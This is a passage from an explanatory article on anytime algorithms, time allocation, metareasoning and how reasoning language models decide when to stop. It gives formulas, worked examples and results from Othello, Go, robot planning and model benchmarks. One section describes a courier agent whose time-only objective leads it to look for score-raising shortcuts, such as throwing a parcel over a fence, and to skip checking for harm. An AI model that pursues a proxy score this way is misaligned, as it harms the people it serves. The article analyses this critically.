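The factor of four applies to time, and the loss in quality depends on the performance profile. For the curve 1 − e^(−0.2t), a contract of 11.5 seconds gives a quality of 0.90 and a contract a quarter as long gives 0.44. At 40 seconds the loss is much smaller, because a ten-second contract reaches 0.86. The factor of four is also a worst case. Just after a long contract finishes, the elapsed time is only about twice its length, so on long runs the ratio varies between 2 and 4. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) describes a fault-finding program with a measured slowdown of about 2.

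A good guess about the deadline also helps. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) and *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) study schedulers that receive such guesses. If the predicted interruption is just after 100 seconds, the scheduler can run contracts of …, 12.5, 25 and 50 seconds, which add up to 100. If the guess is right, the longest finished contract is half the elapsed time. If the interruption comes just before the 50-second contract finishes, the longest finished contract is 25 seconds, about a quarter of the elapsed time, which is the usual worst case.

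### Dividing time between diagnosis and treatment

Many systems chain several algorithms together, and somebody has to divide the time among them. Greenwald and Zilberstein's example is a patient in an emergency room, where a program first makes a diagnosis and then uses it to plan a treatment. Say the program has ten minutes. The diagnosis starts with a 0.2 chance of being right, and each minute of work adds 0.05. The treatment starts with a 0.4 chance of working if the diagnosis is right, and each minute also adds 0.05. With x minutes for diagnosis, the chance of success is

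(0.2 + 0.05x) × (0.4 + 0.05(10 − x)).

The two factors always add up to 1.1, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The best division is therefore seven minutes for diagnosis and three for treatment, which makes both factors 0.55 and the chance of success about 30%. If the program spent all ten minutes on treatment, the chance would be 18%.

Zilberstein derives a formula for curves of the form 1 − e^(−λt), with the overall quality equal to the sum of the two. Out of a total time t, the diagnosis should get

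(ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which diagnosis and treatment improve. At that division, another second would help both stages equally. Adding the qualities is a doubtful choice for medicine, though, because it gives credit for an excellent treatment of the wrong disease.

The problem can become intractable with many components, since Zilberstein proved that finding the best division of time for an arbitrary program is NP-complete. A faster method divides the time inside each module separately, then treats the module as a single component with its own profile. It finds the best overall division if three conditions hold: better input to a component always means better output, no component takes more than a fixed number of inputs, and no two components share an intermediate result. The third condition is the most restrictive. If two parts of a medical program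 use the same blood analysis, time spent on the analysis helps both, so the program can't set their shares separately. Zilberstein offers approximate methods for such cases, but they don't guarantee the best division. When the profiles are probabilistic, the fast method also needs a stricter condition on how output depends on input.

Planning this way produces a contract algorithm, even if each component is interruptible. A program that allots seven minutes to diagnosis and three to treatment will still be working on the diagnosis after five minutes and won't have chosen a treatment. The doubling schedule can make the whole system interruptible, so designers can first build it for known deadlines and convert it afterwards.

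### Checking progress while the algorithm runs

A profile gives an average over many problems, and the algorithm may progress faster or slower on a particular one. A monitor can periodically check the current answer and decide whether to continue. The simplest rule compares stopping now with running for one more step, and continues if the expected gain in quality outweighs the loss from the delay. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, show that this rule is optimal if each improvement is worth no more than the last, the loss from each step's delay never falls, and checking takes negligible time. The rule can stop too early if progress is flat at first and substantial later, a pattern Horvitz and John Breese had found in an algorithm for probabilistic inference.

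Hansen and Zilberstein's own method looks all the way to the deadline. It uses dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and works backwards. Let U(q, t) be the utility of acting at time t on an answer of quality q, including the cost of the time spent. The value of the best policy from that point is

V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · V(q′, t + Δt) },

where the first term is the value of stopping and the second is the expected value of running for another interval Δt. Pr(q′ | q, Δt) is the probability that the answer improves from q to q′ in that interval. A computer can fill in the whole table of decisions beforehand, so during the run the monitor only has to look up the current entry.

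A small example shows how the cost of checking enters. A courier's planner holds a rough, fair or good plan, worth 0, 4 or 40 points. Each step of computation costs 5 points and has a 50% chance of raising the plan by one level. A check, which reveals the current level, costs 1 point. The planner can act after any number of steps without checking, or check first and then decide. The best policy is:

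| Current plan | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | act | act | act |
| Fair | run 1 step, check | run 1 step, check | run 1 step, act |
| Rough | run 2 steps, check | run 1 step, check | act |

If the plan is fair and one step is left, running that step is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 4 − 5 = 17 points, compared with 4 points for acting at once. If two steps are left, running one and then checking leads either to a good plan or to a fair plan with one step left, so it is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 17 − 6 = 22.5 points. Running both steps without checking is worth 21 points, so it is better to check after the first step.

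With a rough plan and three steps left, a planner using the one-step rule stops immediately, because one step subtracts 5 points and adds only 2 on average. A planner following the table runs two steps and then checks, which is worth 7.5 points. If a check subtracted 3 points instead of 1, the planner would do better to run all three steps without checking.

Greenwald and Zilberstein reproduce a larger table of this kind for the travelling-salesman problem. At the start, when the tour is poor, the program runs five steps before its first check. When the tour is one level below the best, the program checks after every step. Close to the deadline, it stops checking because there is too little time left to use the information.

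All of this assumes that the monitor can measure how good the current answer is, which is often impossible before the algorithm has finished. As Hansen and Zilberstein point out, the quality of a tour usually means its length relative to the shortest tour, and the shortest tour is not yet known. Length alone is a poor substitute, since the shortest tour may be 100 miles in one problem and 250 in another. A monitor can sometimes use a bound instead. Anytime Repairing A\*, for example, reports the most by which its path can exceed the optimum. For other tasks, such as making an abstract plan whose details the robot will fill in later, even a bound may be difficult to obtain.

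### How the methods did in tests

In early work, Zilberstein combined a vision module and a path planner in a simulated robot and used the profiles to divide time between them. The planner began with a coarse path and replanned segments in more detail. It found paths about 10% longer than the shortest ones in about 30% of the time a standard search needed.

The fault-finding program also combined two modules, one that looked for conflicts between a machine's expected and observed behaviour and one that chose the next measurement. It used a simplified diagnostic method whose running time grows with the square of the number of components, whereas the original method's grows exponentially. Much of the practical gain probably came from that simplification, and the anytime control added to it.

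Performance profiles take a lot of computation to build. The profile for the 12-city travelling-salesman problem required solving a thousand random problems. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein list further difficulties in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018). Each sample problem has to run to completion, which may be infeasible for the hard problems that need an anytime algorithm. Any change to the algorithm, the problem or the system requires a new profile. The sample problems may differ from the ones the system later meets, and an average over many problems may be a poor guide to the current one.

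Their alternative needs no samples. The monitor records the quality of the answer so far, fits a curve with diminishing returns to it and extends the curve into the future. It refits the curve at every check, about ten times a second. On travelling-salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, they measured how much utility each method lost compared with stopping at the best moment:

| Stopping rule | Loss with a curve fitted during the run | Loss with a profile built beforehand |
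|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead to the best future answer | 1.1–1.6% | 1.8–3.7% |
| Looks one step ahead | 14–37% | 34–57% |

For the tour-improving algorithm, the choice of stopping rule mattered more than the source of the forecast. A rule that looks one step ahead is optimal under diminishing returns, but this algorithm has stretches with little or no progress, and the rule often stopped in one of them. Progress was smoother in simulated path planning, and the one-step rule did nearly as well as the far-sighted rule when it used the fitted curve. Profiles built beforehand did much worse than fitted curves in this task. On one map of a coal mine, the far-sighted rule scored 56 points with a profile and 88 with a fitted curve.

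This is good evidence for forecasting during the run, but the monitor needs an estimate of the quality of an unfinished answer. For the tours, Svegliato and colleagues based this estimate on a lower bound on tour length, the length of the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. A designer has to find such a bound for each new kind of problem, and many tasks have no obvious one.

A changing environment can also make it hard to decide when to stop. Zilberstein showed that setting the running time in advance is optimal if the algorithm's profile is fixed and the value of an answer at each future moment is predictable. Chess meets the second condition because the position doesn't change while the program runs. Intensive care, stock trading and motorway driving don't meet it, so the monitor also needs a model of how the situation will develop. Svegliato and colleagues didn't include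 such a model and assumed that only the algorithm's progress was uncertain.

An algorithm doesn't need these forecasts to be interruptible. A planner that finds a route quickly and keeps the best one so far is useful even if a fixed time limit or an impatient user stops it.

### Stopping the planner does not stop the robot

Interrupting a robot's anytime planner usually makes the robot act. In the control loop of Svegliato and colleagues, the monitor halts the algorithm and returns the current plan, which the robot carries out. They tested this on a small wheeled robot in an office with boxes on the floor. The longer the planner ran, the less likely its path was to hit something. The robot went around the boxes when the researchers set a low penalty for planning time, but with a high penalty it stopped planning early and took a dangerous path between them.

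The stopping rule worked correctly in both cases. It compared the risk of a collision with the delay, using weights the researchers had chosen, and a heavy weight on delay made the dangerous path score better. A deliberation limit set this way can therefore make an agent less safe.

More planning made this robot safer because it measured the quality of a plan by the risk of a collision. For a courier that measures quality by delivery time, more planning may only uncover the option of throwing the parcel over the fence. A performance profile forecasts how fast the quality score will rise, but not whether the plans that achieve it are harmful.

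A robot that has to stop safely needs a safe action to fall back on, and an anytime algorithm does not provide one. In Dean and Boddy's model, a robot that has not yet worked out a response does nothing, which the model assigns a utility of zero in every situation. That is reasonable when a robot beside a conveyor belt misses an object, but standing still may be the worst choice for a delivery robot halfway across a road. The designer has to specify what the robot should do when it halts in each kind of situation. The designer also has to check the planner's first rough plan as carefully as its last, because the robot will act on the first if planning is interrupted early.

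## Can a program calculate whether more thinking is worth its cost?

A program can calculate whether more thinking is worthwhile if it can estimate how likely the thinking is to change its choice and how much better the new choice would be. It can do this exactly in small examples, but in realistic problems it has to approximate, because the exact calculation often takes longer than the thinking it is supposed to regulate.

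Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. A monitor with a performance profile only decides whether to keep running one algorithm. A game-playing program has to choose which of thousands of positions to examine next, and some matter far more than others to its choice of move.

### Computations as actions

In the book *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action. A computation takes time and has an uncertain result, like driving down a street, but it changes nothing outside the program, so its only benefit is a better choice of external action. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues traced the idea to two independent proposals from 1968, one of them I. J. Good's plan for a chess program.

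Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, sets out the book's formula. The value of a computation S is

V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|),

where α is the action that the agent would take now, α_S is the action it would take after the computation, U is the utility of an action, and TC(|S|) is the cost of the time that S takes. The agent doesn't know the result of S beforehand, so it averages over the possible results.

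Suppose a robot's best action is worth 10, and a computation will show an alternative to be worth either 7 or 11, with equal chance. If the alternative is worth 7, the robot keeps its first choice and gains nothing. If it is worth 11, the robot switches and gains 1. The expected gain from the computation is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, before subtracting any value lost to delay. The robot should run the computation if the delay would lose 0.3 and act at once if it would lose 0.6.

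A computation about the current favourite can also be valuable. Suppose the robot estimates that its favourite action is worth 10 and the alternative 9, and a computation would show that the favourite is worth either 7 or 13, with equal probability. If the result is 13, the robot keeps its original choice and gains nothing from the computation. If the result is 7, it switches to the alternative and gains 2, so the computation is worth 1 on average. If no possible result would change the robot's choice, the computation is worth nothing, however much the robot would learn from it.

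Under the ideal control rule, the agent runs the computation with the highest value, recalculates, and repeats until no computation has a positive value. Then it acts. The formula assumes that a delay lowers the value of every action by the same amount, which would be wrong for a courier if one of the routes crosses a bridge that is about to close.

### Where looking one step ahead fails

The true value of a computation depends on what the agent might compute after it, and the number of possible continuations can be huge. Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption avoids considering them by valuing each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards.

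Suppose the robot's best action is again worth 10, but the alternative is now estimated at 7, and each computation moves that estimate up or down by 2 with equal chance. One computation leaves the estimate at 5 or 9. Both are below 10, so the robot's choice stays the same and the computation is worth nothing. Two computations leave the estimate at 3, 7 or 11, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the estimate is 11, the robot switches and gains 1, so the two computations together are worth 0.25.

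If each computation subtracts 0.1 from the net value, a robot that looks only one computation ahead acts at once. It would do better to run one computation, stop if the estimate falls to 5, and run another if it rises to 9. From 9, the second computation leads to 7 or 11, as in the first example, and is worth 0.5. The plan's net value is −0.1 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.1.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a more realistic case, in which an emergency manager uses weather simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. In the model, evacuating a city costs 1 and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20. Each city starts with a 10% chance of a damaging hit, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager evacuates by default. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5%. Staying then has an expected cost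 of 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as evacuating, so the simulation is worth nothing by itself. A second reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 3.3% and the expected cost of staying to 0.67, which saves 0.33 compared with evacuating. The probability that both simulations are reassuring is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so running two is worth about 0.29.

The one-step rule may stop too early, but Hay and colleagues prove that it never continues when it should stop. An optimal agent could always do one more computation and then act, so if that plan beats acting now, the best plan does too. They also prove that stopping is right if the rule would stop now and in every situation that further computation could lead to.

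Hay and colleagues show that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility the agent gives up for each computation. The value of perfect information is the utility the agent would gain on average if it learned the true worth of every action before choosing.

Even under the best policy, a single run can still lose more utility to thinking than the decision is worth. In an example from the same paper, one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal chance. The agent can simulate the second action as often as it likes. Perfect information is worth 1/12, or about 0.083. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But from a tie, the next two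 results cancel out with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. In about one run in 650, this happens eight times in a row from the start, so the agent runs at least 18 simulations and loses at least 0.09. Continuing is still correct each time, because a tie returns the agent to its original prospects and it can't recover the utility it has already lost.

### Othello

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald tested their approach on Othello, a board game with a modest number of legal moves in each position. The usual method, alpha-beta search, looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. Their program, MGSS\*, had no fixed depth. At each step it expanded the position with the highest estimated value of computation, and it moved when no expansion was worth the time. They report that MGSS\* soundly beat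 alpha-beta while expanding significantly fewer positions, with both programs using the same evaluation function. They also show that the single-step assumption is untenable in general.

MGSS\* generated all the replies to a position in one step, which wastes effort when the first few replies already show that a move is bad. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), describes a successor, MGSS2, that generates one reply at a time. To do this, the program needs an estimate for a position whose replies it has only partly examined. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. If n replies are still unexamined and each has a probability Q(x) of scoring x or lower, the lowest of them scores x or lower with probability

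1 − (1 − Q(x))ⁿ.

If a move has four unexamined replies, and each independently has a 20% chance of refuting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A move that has survived half the possible replies may therefore deserve a much lower estimate than its results so far suggest. The program can ignore a position if even the best possible result there could not change its choice of move, because examining that position has no value.

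| Opponent | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions searched by MGSS2 | Positions searched by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta to depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta to depth 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 matched the shallower search while examining about a fifth as many positions, and beat the deeper one while examining about a sixtieth as many. The win counts are weak evidence of better play. A player facing an equal opponent would score 6–2 or better about 14% of the time, and Russell had adjusted the cost of time for each opponent so that MGSS2 would play at least as well. The reduction in positions examined is much too large to be luck.

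Examining fewer positions does not always save time, because choosing them carefully takes time too. Frank makes this point in *Rational partial state-graph search* about MGSS\*, whose running time grew faster than its search tree. Frank mainly criticizes the single-step assumption, which made MGSS\* stop as soon as no single expansion could change its move. Eric Baum and Warren Smith later designed a search that dropped this assumption. Still, alpha-beta and its variants remained dominant in Othello, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Radovilsky and Shimony's *Generalized model for rational game tree search* (2004) called brute-force search the best contender in chess. A likely reason is that computers can examine positions in these games so quickly that choosing them carefully is seldom worth the time.

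Russell and Wefald applied the same rule to route finding, with an algorithm called DTA\*. Prasangsit (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, explains how it chooses what to examine. Suppose the courier estimates 20 minutes if it turns left and 23 if it turns right, and its estimates never exceed the true times. More search can raise these estimates but never lower them, so searching to the right can't make that turn look better. The courier should search to the left, and its choice will change only if every route there turns out to take more than 23 minutes. DTA\* begins with the route least likely to take that long, because if its estimate stays below 23, the decision is settled. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) objects that the utility estimates in DTA\* cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory.

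### Choosing simulations in Go

Go has many more legal moves than Othello, and a position is hard to judge without playing on. Monte Carlo tree search handles this by simulating many partly random games from the current position and favouring moves that lead to wins. A widely used method called UCT treats the choice of which move to simulate next as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one without wasting money on bad ones.

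Hay and colleagues argue that the bandit problem is the wrong model for choosing which moves to simulate. A gambler loses money on each pull of a bad machine, but a simulated game takes the same computing time whether the simulated move is good or bad. Only the move the program finally plays affects its score. Bandit methods therefore simulate unpromising moves too rarely. They also have no rule for stopping, because they are designed for a gambler who keeps playing indefinitely.

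Another difference is that the value of learning about one option depends on the others. In many bandit problems, the gambler can give each machine a score based only on its own record and always play the machine with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such scoring works for computations. In their example, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third option has a known value. The agent can find out the true value of A or B at a cost of 0.2 each. The gains below are net of that cost and assume the best decisions afterwards:

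| Value of the third option | Gain from checking A first | Gain from checking B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Changing only the third option's value can change which option the agent should check first, even if A and B stay the same. When the third option is worth 0, B is still better than it after a bad result, so checking B only helps the agent decide whether to check A next. If the third option is worth 1, the agent can respond to a bad result for B by switching to the third option, which is then worth four times as much as B.

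Hay and colleagues instead treat metareasoning as a decision problem of its own. Its states are the results that the agent has seen so far, and its moves are the available computations plus the move of stopping. Each computation costs c, and stopping earns the estimated value of the best action. A policy that runs N computations has a value of

E[max μᵢ − cN],

where μᵢ is the estimate for action i when the agent stops. Solving this exactly is usually too hard, so they propose a "blinkered" policy. It looks any number of computations ahead but assumes that all of them will concern the same action. This fixes the error in the earlier example, where the one-step rule missed the value of examining the alternative twice. In a test with 25 options, the blinkered policy beat every other method they tried.

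For Go, they modified a strong program called Pachi and played it on a 9 × 9 board against the original version, which used UCT. The new version used an upper bound on the value of each simulation to choose among its immediate moves, and UCT deeper in the tree. It stopped simulating when the bound fell below a threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games. The advantage was smaller with lower budgets, where stopping early led to poor moves, and with higher ones, where the saved simulations added little. The result depends partly on the threshold, which they had tuned in separate games.

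They kept UCT below the first move because simulations there improve the estimate of a position but do not directly settle a choice, and the theory had no good account of their value. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, later developed a measure for tree search that also goes beyond the one-step view.

### Who decides how long to think about thinking?

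Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so a program that tries to decide everything while it runs faces the same regress that Winter and Elster raised as an objection to optimal search. Russell and Subramanian warn that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem, so perfect metareasoning is seldom useful.

The usual solution is to make the top level use so little computation that nobody needs to regulate it. The single-step assumption does this, as do the upper bounds in the Go program. Eric Horvitz's doctoral work, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, tested the approach in a system called Protos, which used information about its own progress to decide when to stop computing and act. Horvitz found that devoting some scarce computing resources to deciding how to reason can be worthwhile.

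A designer can also do some of the work in advance. MGSS2 looked up standard probability distributions in tables that Russell had prepared before the games. Russell and Wefald also proposed converting slow deliberation into rules that link a situation directly to a decision. In *Do the right thing*, Furcy (1999) summarises how rough rules can fire quickly as defaults and more precise ones can override them if there is time. But the rules take up memory, and the agent needs time to find the one that fits, so adding more eventually slows it down.

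A third approach is to work out a policy for the whole metareasoning problem offline, before the agent has to act. Callaway and colleagues built a learning algorithm that does this. Before costs, the value of a computation is at least its value if the agent acts straight afterwards, and at most the value of perfect information. Both bounds are easier to calculate than the true value. The algorithm estimates the true value by taking a weighted average of these bounds and the value of perfect information about only those facts that bear on the computation, then subtracting a weighted cost. It finds good weights by trying different ones on thousands of practice problems. After that, the agent only has to calculate a few numbers before each computation.

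They tested the learned policy on choices between two to five options and on planning problems with two to six steps. The scores are average rewards after subtracting the cost of computation, given per step for planning:

| Method | Choosing an option | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | too slow to compute for larger problems |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
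| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy scores slightly higher than the learned one in simple choices, so learning mainly helps in planning, where one computation can affect the value of many plans. Computing as much as possible did by far the worst on average in both tests, so even a crude stopping rule is much better than none. But these averages cover a wide range of computation costs, and unlimited thinking does well when the cost is near zero.

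The tornado problem included the time spent on metareasoning, which here meant choosing the next simulation. The manager had 24 hours and one supercomputer, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Each choice took one to three milliseconds. The learned policy led to better evacuations than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, even when Callaway and colleagues assumed that each choice took 3.6 seconds. This case is favourable because the simulations are slow and choosing among them is fast. In Othello, where examining a position takes very little time, the same overhead could easily cancel the benefit.

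Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* applied the offline approach to the board game Hex. It started from UCT and used reinforcement learning to train policies that beat UCT when the number of computations was small.

Learning offline does not remove the regress entirely, because the designer still has to decide once how long to train. The method also requires an accurate model of how the agent's own computations change its estimates. Callaway and colleagues assumed the agent had an exact model, which is much easier to provide for simulated slot machines than for a large program.

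### The calculation inherits the agent's objective

Every quantity in these formulas, apart from the probabilities, comes from the agent's objective, so the courier that counts only minutes will value its computations in minutes. Suppose it could check whether the clock stops when the parcel crosses the property line. If there is a 10% chance that it does, and throwing the parcel over the fence would then save a minute, the check is worth 0.1 minutes. If the check takes a thousandth of a minute, the courier should run it.

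The courier could also calculate whether the throw would break the contents. The answer wouldn't change the delivery time, so the calculation has no value under the courier's objective, and the courier will skip it to save time. Metareasoning here fails to correct the proxy objective, and it also directs the agent's thinking towards ways of raising the score and away from harms that the score leaves out.

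The stopping rule gives little protection either, because it allows more computation as computing gets cheaper. Hay and colleagues' upper bound on the average number of computations an optimal agent runs doubles when the cost of each computation is halved.

With a better objective, the same calculation can make an agent more careful. In the tornado problem, the heavy penalty of 20 for leaving people in a city that the tornado hits makes evacuation the default, and the manager needs at least two reassuring simulations to decide against it. Callaway and colleagues chose that penalty. If they had set it at 5, staying would have had an expected penalty of 0.5, and the manager would have left people in the city without running any simulations unless a warning seemed likely enough to justify one. The formula cannot show which penalty is right. An agent that was unsure could treat asking a person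 as one more computation, but only if its designers had represented that uncertainty in its objective.

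## Do language models that reason step by step stop at the right point?

Language models that reason step by step often do not stop at the right point. On a single question, they tend to keep writing after they have reached the right answer. When several questions share a budget, they divide it mainly according to the order of the questions. Training can remove much of the waste on single questions, and some methods halve the amount of text with little or no loss of accuracy.

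A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes intermediate steps, such as the lines of a calculation, until it produces a marker that ends the reasoning, and then it writes its answer. Each token adds to the computing time and the bill. Nothing in this process compares the expected gain from further steps with the added time and expense, a comparison Russell and Wefald wanted programs to make.

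Software can also insert the end marker and force an answer at any point, which makes a reasoning model resemble an anytime algorithm. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, did this at many points along the same chains of reasoning and found three stages. Answers forced early are short and often wrong. If forced later, the model makes up for missing steps by writing a longer answer, and accuracy rises. Eventually accuracy levels off, and further steps mostly re-check the result. Continuing can do harm, because the model may get stuck in a loop or change a right answer to a wrong one.

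Wei and colleagues' rule stops the reasoning when the end marker is among the five most likely next tokens, or when it has ranked fairly high for several sentences in a row. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the rule cut the number of tokens by more than 30% on average, with about the same accuracy.

### A stopping signal that ordinary sampling hides

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues describe a response in which a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before stopping. For each of the three models they examined, more than half of the responses contained further steps after the correct answer first appeared. This somewhat overstates the waste, because a model has no confirmation that its answer is right until it has checked it.

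Ordinary sampling chooses each token by its probability at that moment. Huang and colleagues instead kept several partial chains at once and ranked them by the average log-probability of all their tokens so far. When the end marker appeared among the candidates on a highly ranked chain, it usually came top. They compared the methods on 100 mathematics problems with a model of seven billion parameters:

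| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Search that ranks chains by their latest token | 79% | 2,129 |
| Search that ranks chains by all their tokens | 92% | 2,609 |

Ranking by the latest token also shortens responses, but it stops many of them too early. Even at a good stopping point, the end marker can have a low probability as the next token, so ordinary sampling often does not select it.

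The search takes extra computation because it generates several chains to return one, so Huang and colleagues used it in training. Two of every eight practice attempts came from the search and the rest from ordinary sampling, and reinforcement learning then strengthened whatever had worked. After training, Qwen3-8B with ordinary sampling used 3,015 tokens per response instead of 5,640 on a standard mathematics test, and its accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. Reinforcement learning without the search cut the figure to 4,470 tokens, so the search accounts for a little over half of the saving. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, tokens fell from 18,342 to 10,052 and accuracy from 67.3% to 66.6%.

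### One budget for many questions

A model that stops as soon as it finishes each answer can still use its tokens badly if other questions need them. Suppose an exam allows 10,000 tokens for three questions. Question A is worth 4 points and takes 8,000 tokens, B is worth 6 and takes 3,000, and C is worth 5 and takes 4,000. A model that starts with A earns 4 points and has too few tokens left for B or C, while one that skips A can answer both and earn 11. Ranking the questions by points per token puts B first, C second and A last, much like the ratio rule for digging up buried treasure.

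Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, set exams of this kind to seven reasoning models. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, a visible point value for every question, and one token budget for all of them. The models could skip questions, change the order or come back later. In one version the points were random numbers from 1 to 15. Fan and colleagues then measured how strongly the tokens spent on a question went with its points and with its place in the exam. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and −1 means that later questions always get less:

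| Questions in the exam | Correlation of spending with points | Correlation of spending with position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.38 |
| 20 | 0.11 | −0.48 |

The models hardly responded to the points. In the longest exams, the five open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions.

To test whether the models had chosen good questions to work on, Fan and colleagues had each model answer each question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and calculated its points per token. In ten-question exams, the questions a model chose overlapped by 59% with those that earned it the most points per token, exactly as expected by chance. They overlapped by 76% with the earliest questions. About 32% of the tokens went to questions the model had failed even with the larger budget.

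Telling the models to plan how to use their budget helped them reach more questions, but it didn't make them prioritise the ones worth more. Question order mattered most for the two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek-V4. They scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least than when the easy questions came first. The open models had lower scores, but these mostly held steady.

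In the 20-question exams, a fixed equal share for each question beat all seven models, by 5.0 points on average. In the five-question exams, the models did 2.6 points better than an equal split. The equal-split condition gave each question its own prompt, so some of the difference in long exams may come from questions interfering with one another when they share a prompt.

In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) calculated a score for the best possible allocation, which Fan and colleagues did not do. Their test separates planning from solving. They first recorded which problems each of 20 models solved and how many tokens it used. They then gave each model a pool of about 30 problems and a budget equal to half its recorded token total. The model had to submit a plan stating which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. They defined the best allocation as the one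 a planner with access to the records would choose.

When only the total budget was binding, the plans missed about 50% of the value of the best allocation. When the tokens assigned to each problem were binding too, they missed 88%. On a scale where a random order scores 0 and the best allocation scores 1, the plans averaged 0.10 in the first case and −0.60 in the second. More reasoning before planning did not reliably help.

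A real planner probably couldn't close these gaps completely. The ideal planner knows which recorded attempts succeeded, and under binding allotments a problem that gets one token fewer than its recorded attempt used scores nothing, even if the model could have solved it with fewer tokens. But the models' own allotments were clearly poor. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each plan's choice and order of problems but gave every problem an equal share of tokens, this change alone recovered 57% of the difference between the two conditions.

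The exam results conflict with those of Huang and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. Both groups tested Qwen3-8B and the same seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. A confident chain of reasoning is a sign that one answer is finished, but it doesn't show how much the next thousand tokens would help on another question. The sign may also never appear on questions the model can't solve, which took up a third of the exam tokens. Huang and colleagues also found that models don't use this signal under ordinary sampling.

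Cao, Qin and Wang (2026) reached a similar view with a different method in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. They asked a model to estimate its chance of success before and after solving a problem. The estimates were useful only when a separate control program used them to decide whether to accept the answer, try again or combine several attempts. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores without retraining.

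### Training the model, or training a supervisor

An early attempt to build the value of computation into a language model was *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), by De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues. Their reward for a chain of reasoning was

log P(correct answer | question and chain) − log P(correct answer | question) − γ × number of tokens,

where P is the probability that the model itself assigns and γ is the price of a token. Say that a token costs 0.005. A chain of 100 tokens that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 gains 1.39 and costs 0.5, so its reward is 0.89. A chain of 300 tokens that raises the probability to 0.9 gains 1.50 and costs 1.50, so its reward is zero. If the model would give the correct answer with probability 0.95 anyway, no chain longer than about ten tokens can pay for itself.

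De Sabbata and colleagues generated four chains of reasoning for each training question, kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle five times. Llama-3.1-8B then averaged 63.5% accuracy and 146 tokens per answer across several sets of questions. An earlier method that rewarded only correctness averaged 61.9% and 215 tokens. The margins of error for accuracy overlap, so the reduction in tokens is better supported than the gain in accuracy.

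The reward uses the correct answer, whereas in Russell and Wefald's formula the agent judges a computation by its own estimate of how good its actions are. After training, the model has no answer key and does not calculate the value of a computation. It has only learned habits that earned reward on the training questions, much like the policies that Callaway and colleagues worked out offline.

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a smaller one to supervise it. The controller has four billion parameters. At the end of a paragraph of reasoning, it reads the text so far and picks one of four actions: let the model continue, tell it to be more concise, tell it to skip unnecessary steps, or tell it to finish and answer. Reinforcement learning teaches the controller which action to take when. A wrong answer earns the same penalty at any length.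 A correct answer earns a basic reward plus a bonus of

λ × (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min),

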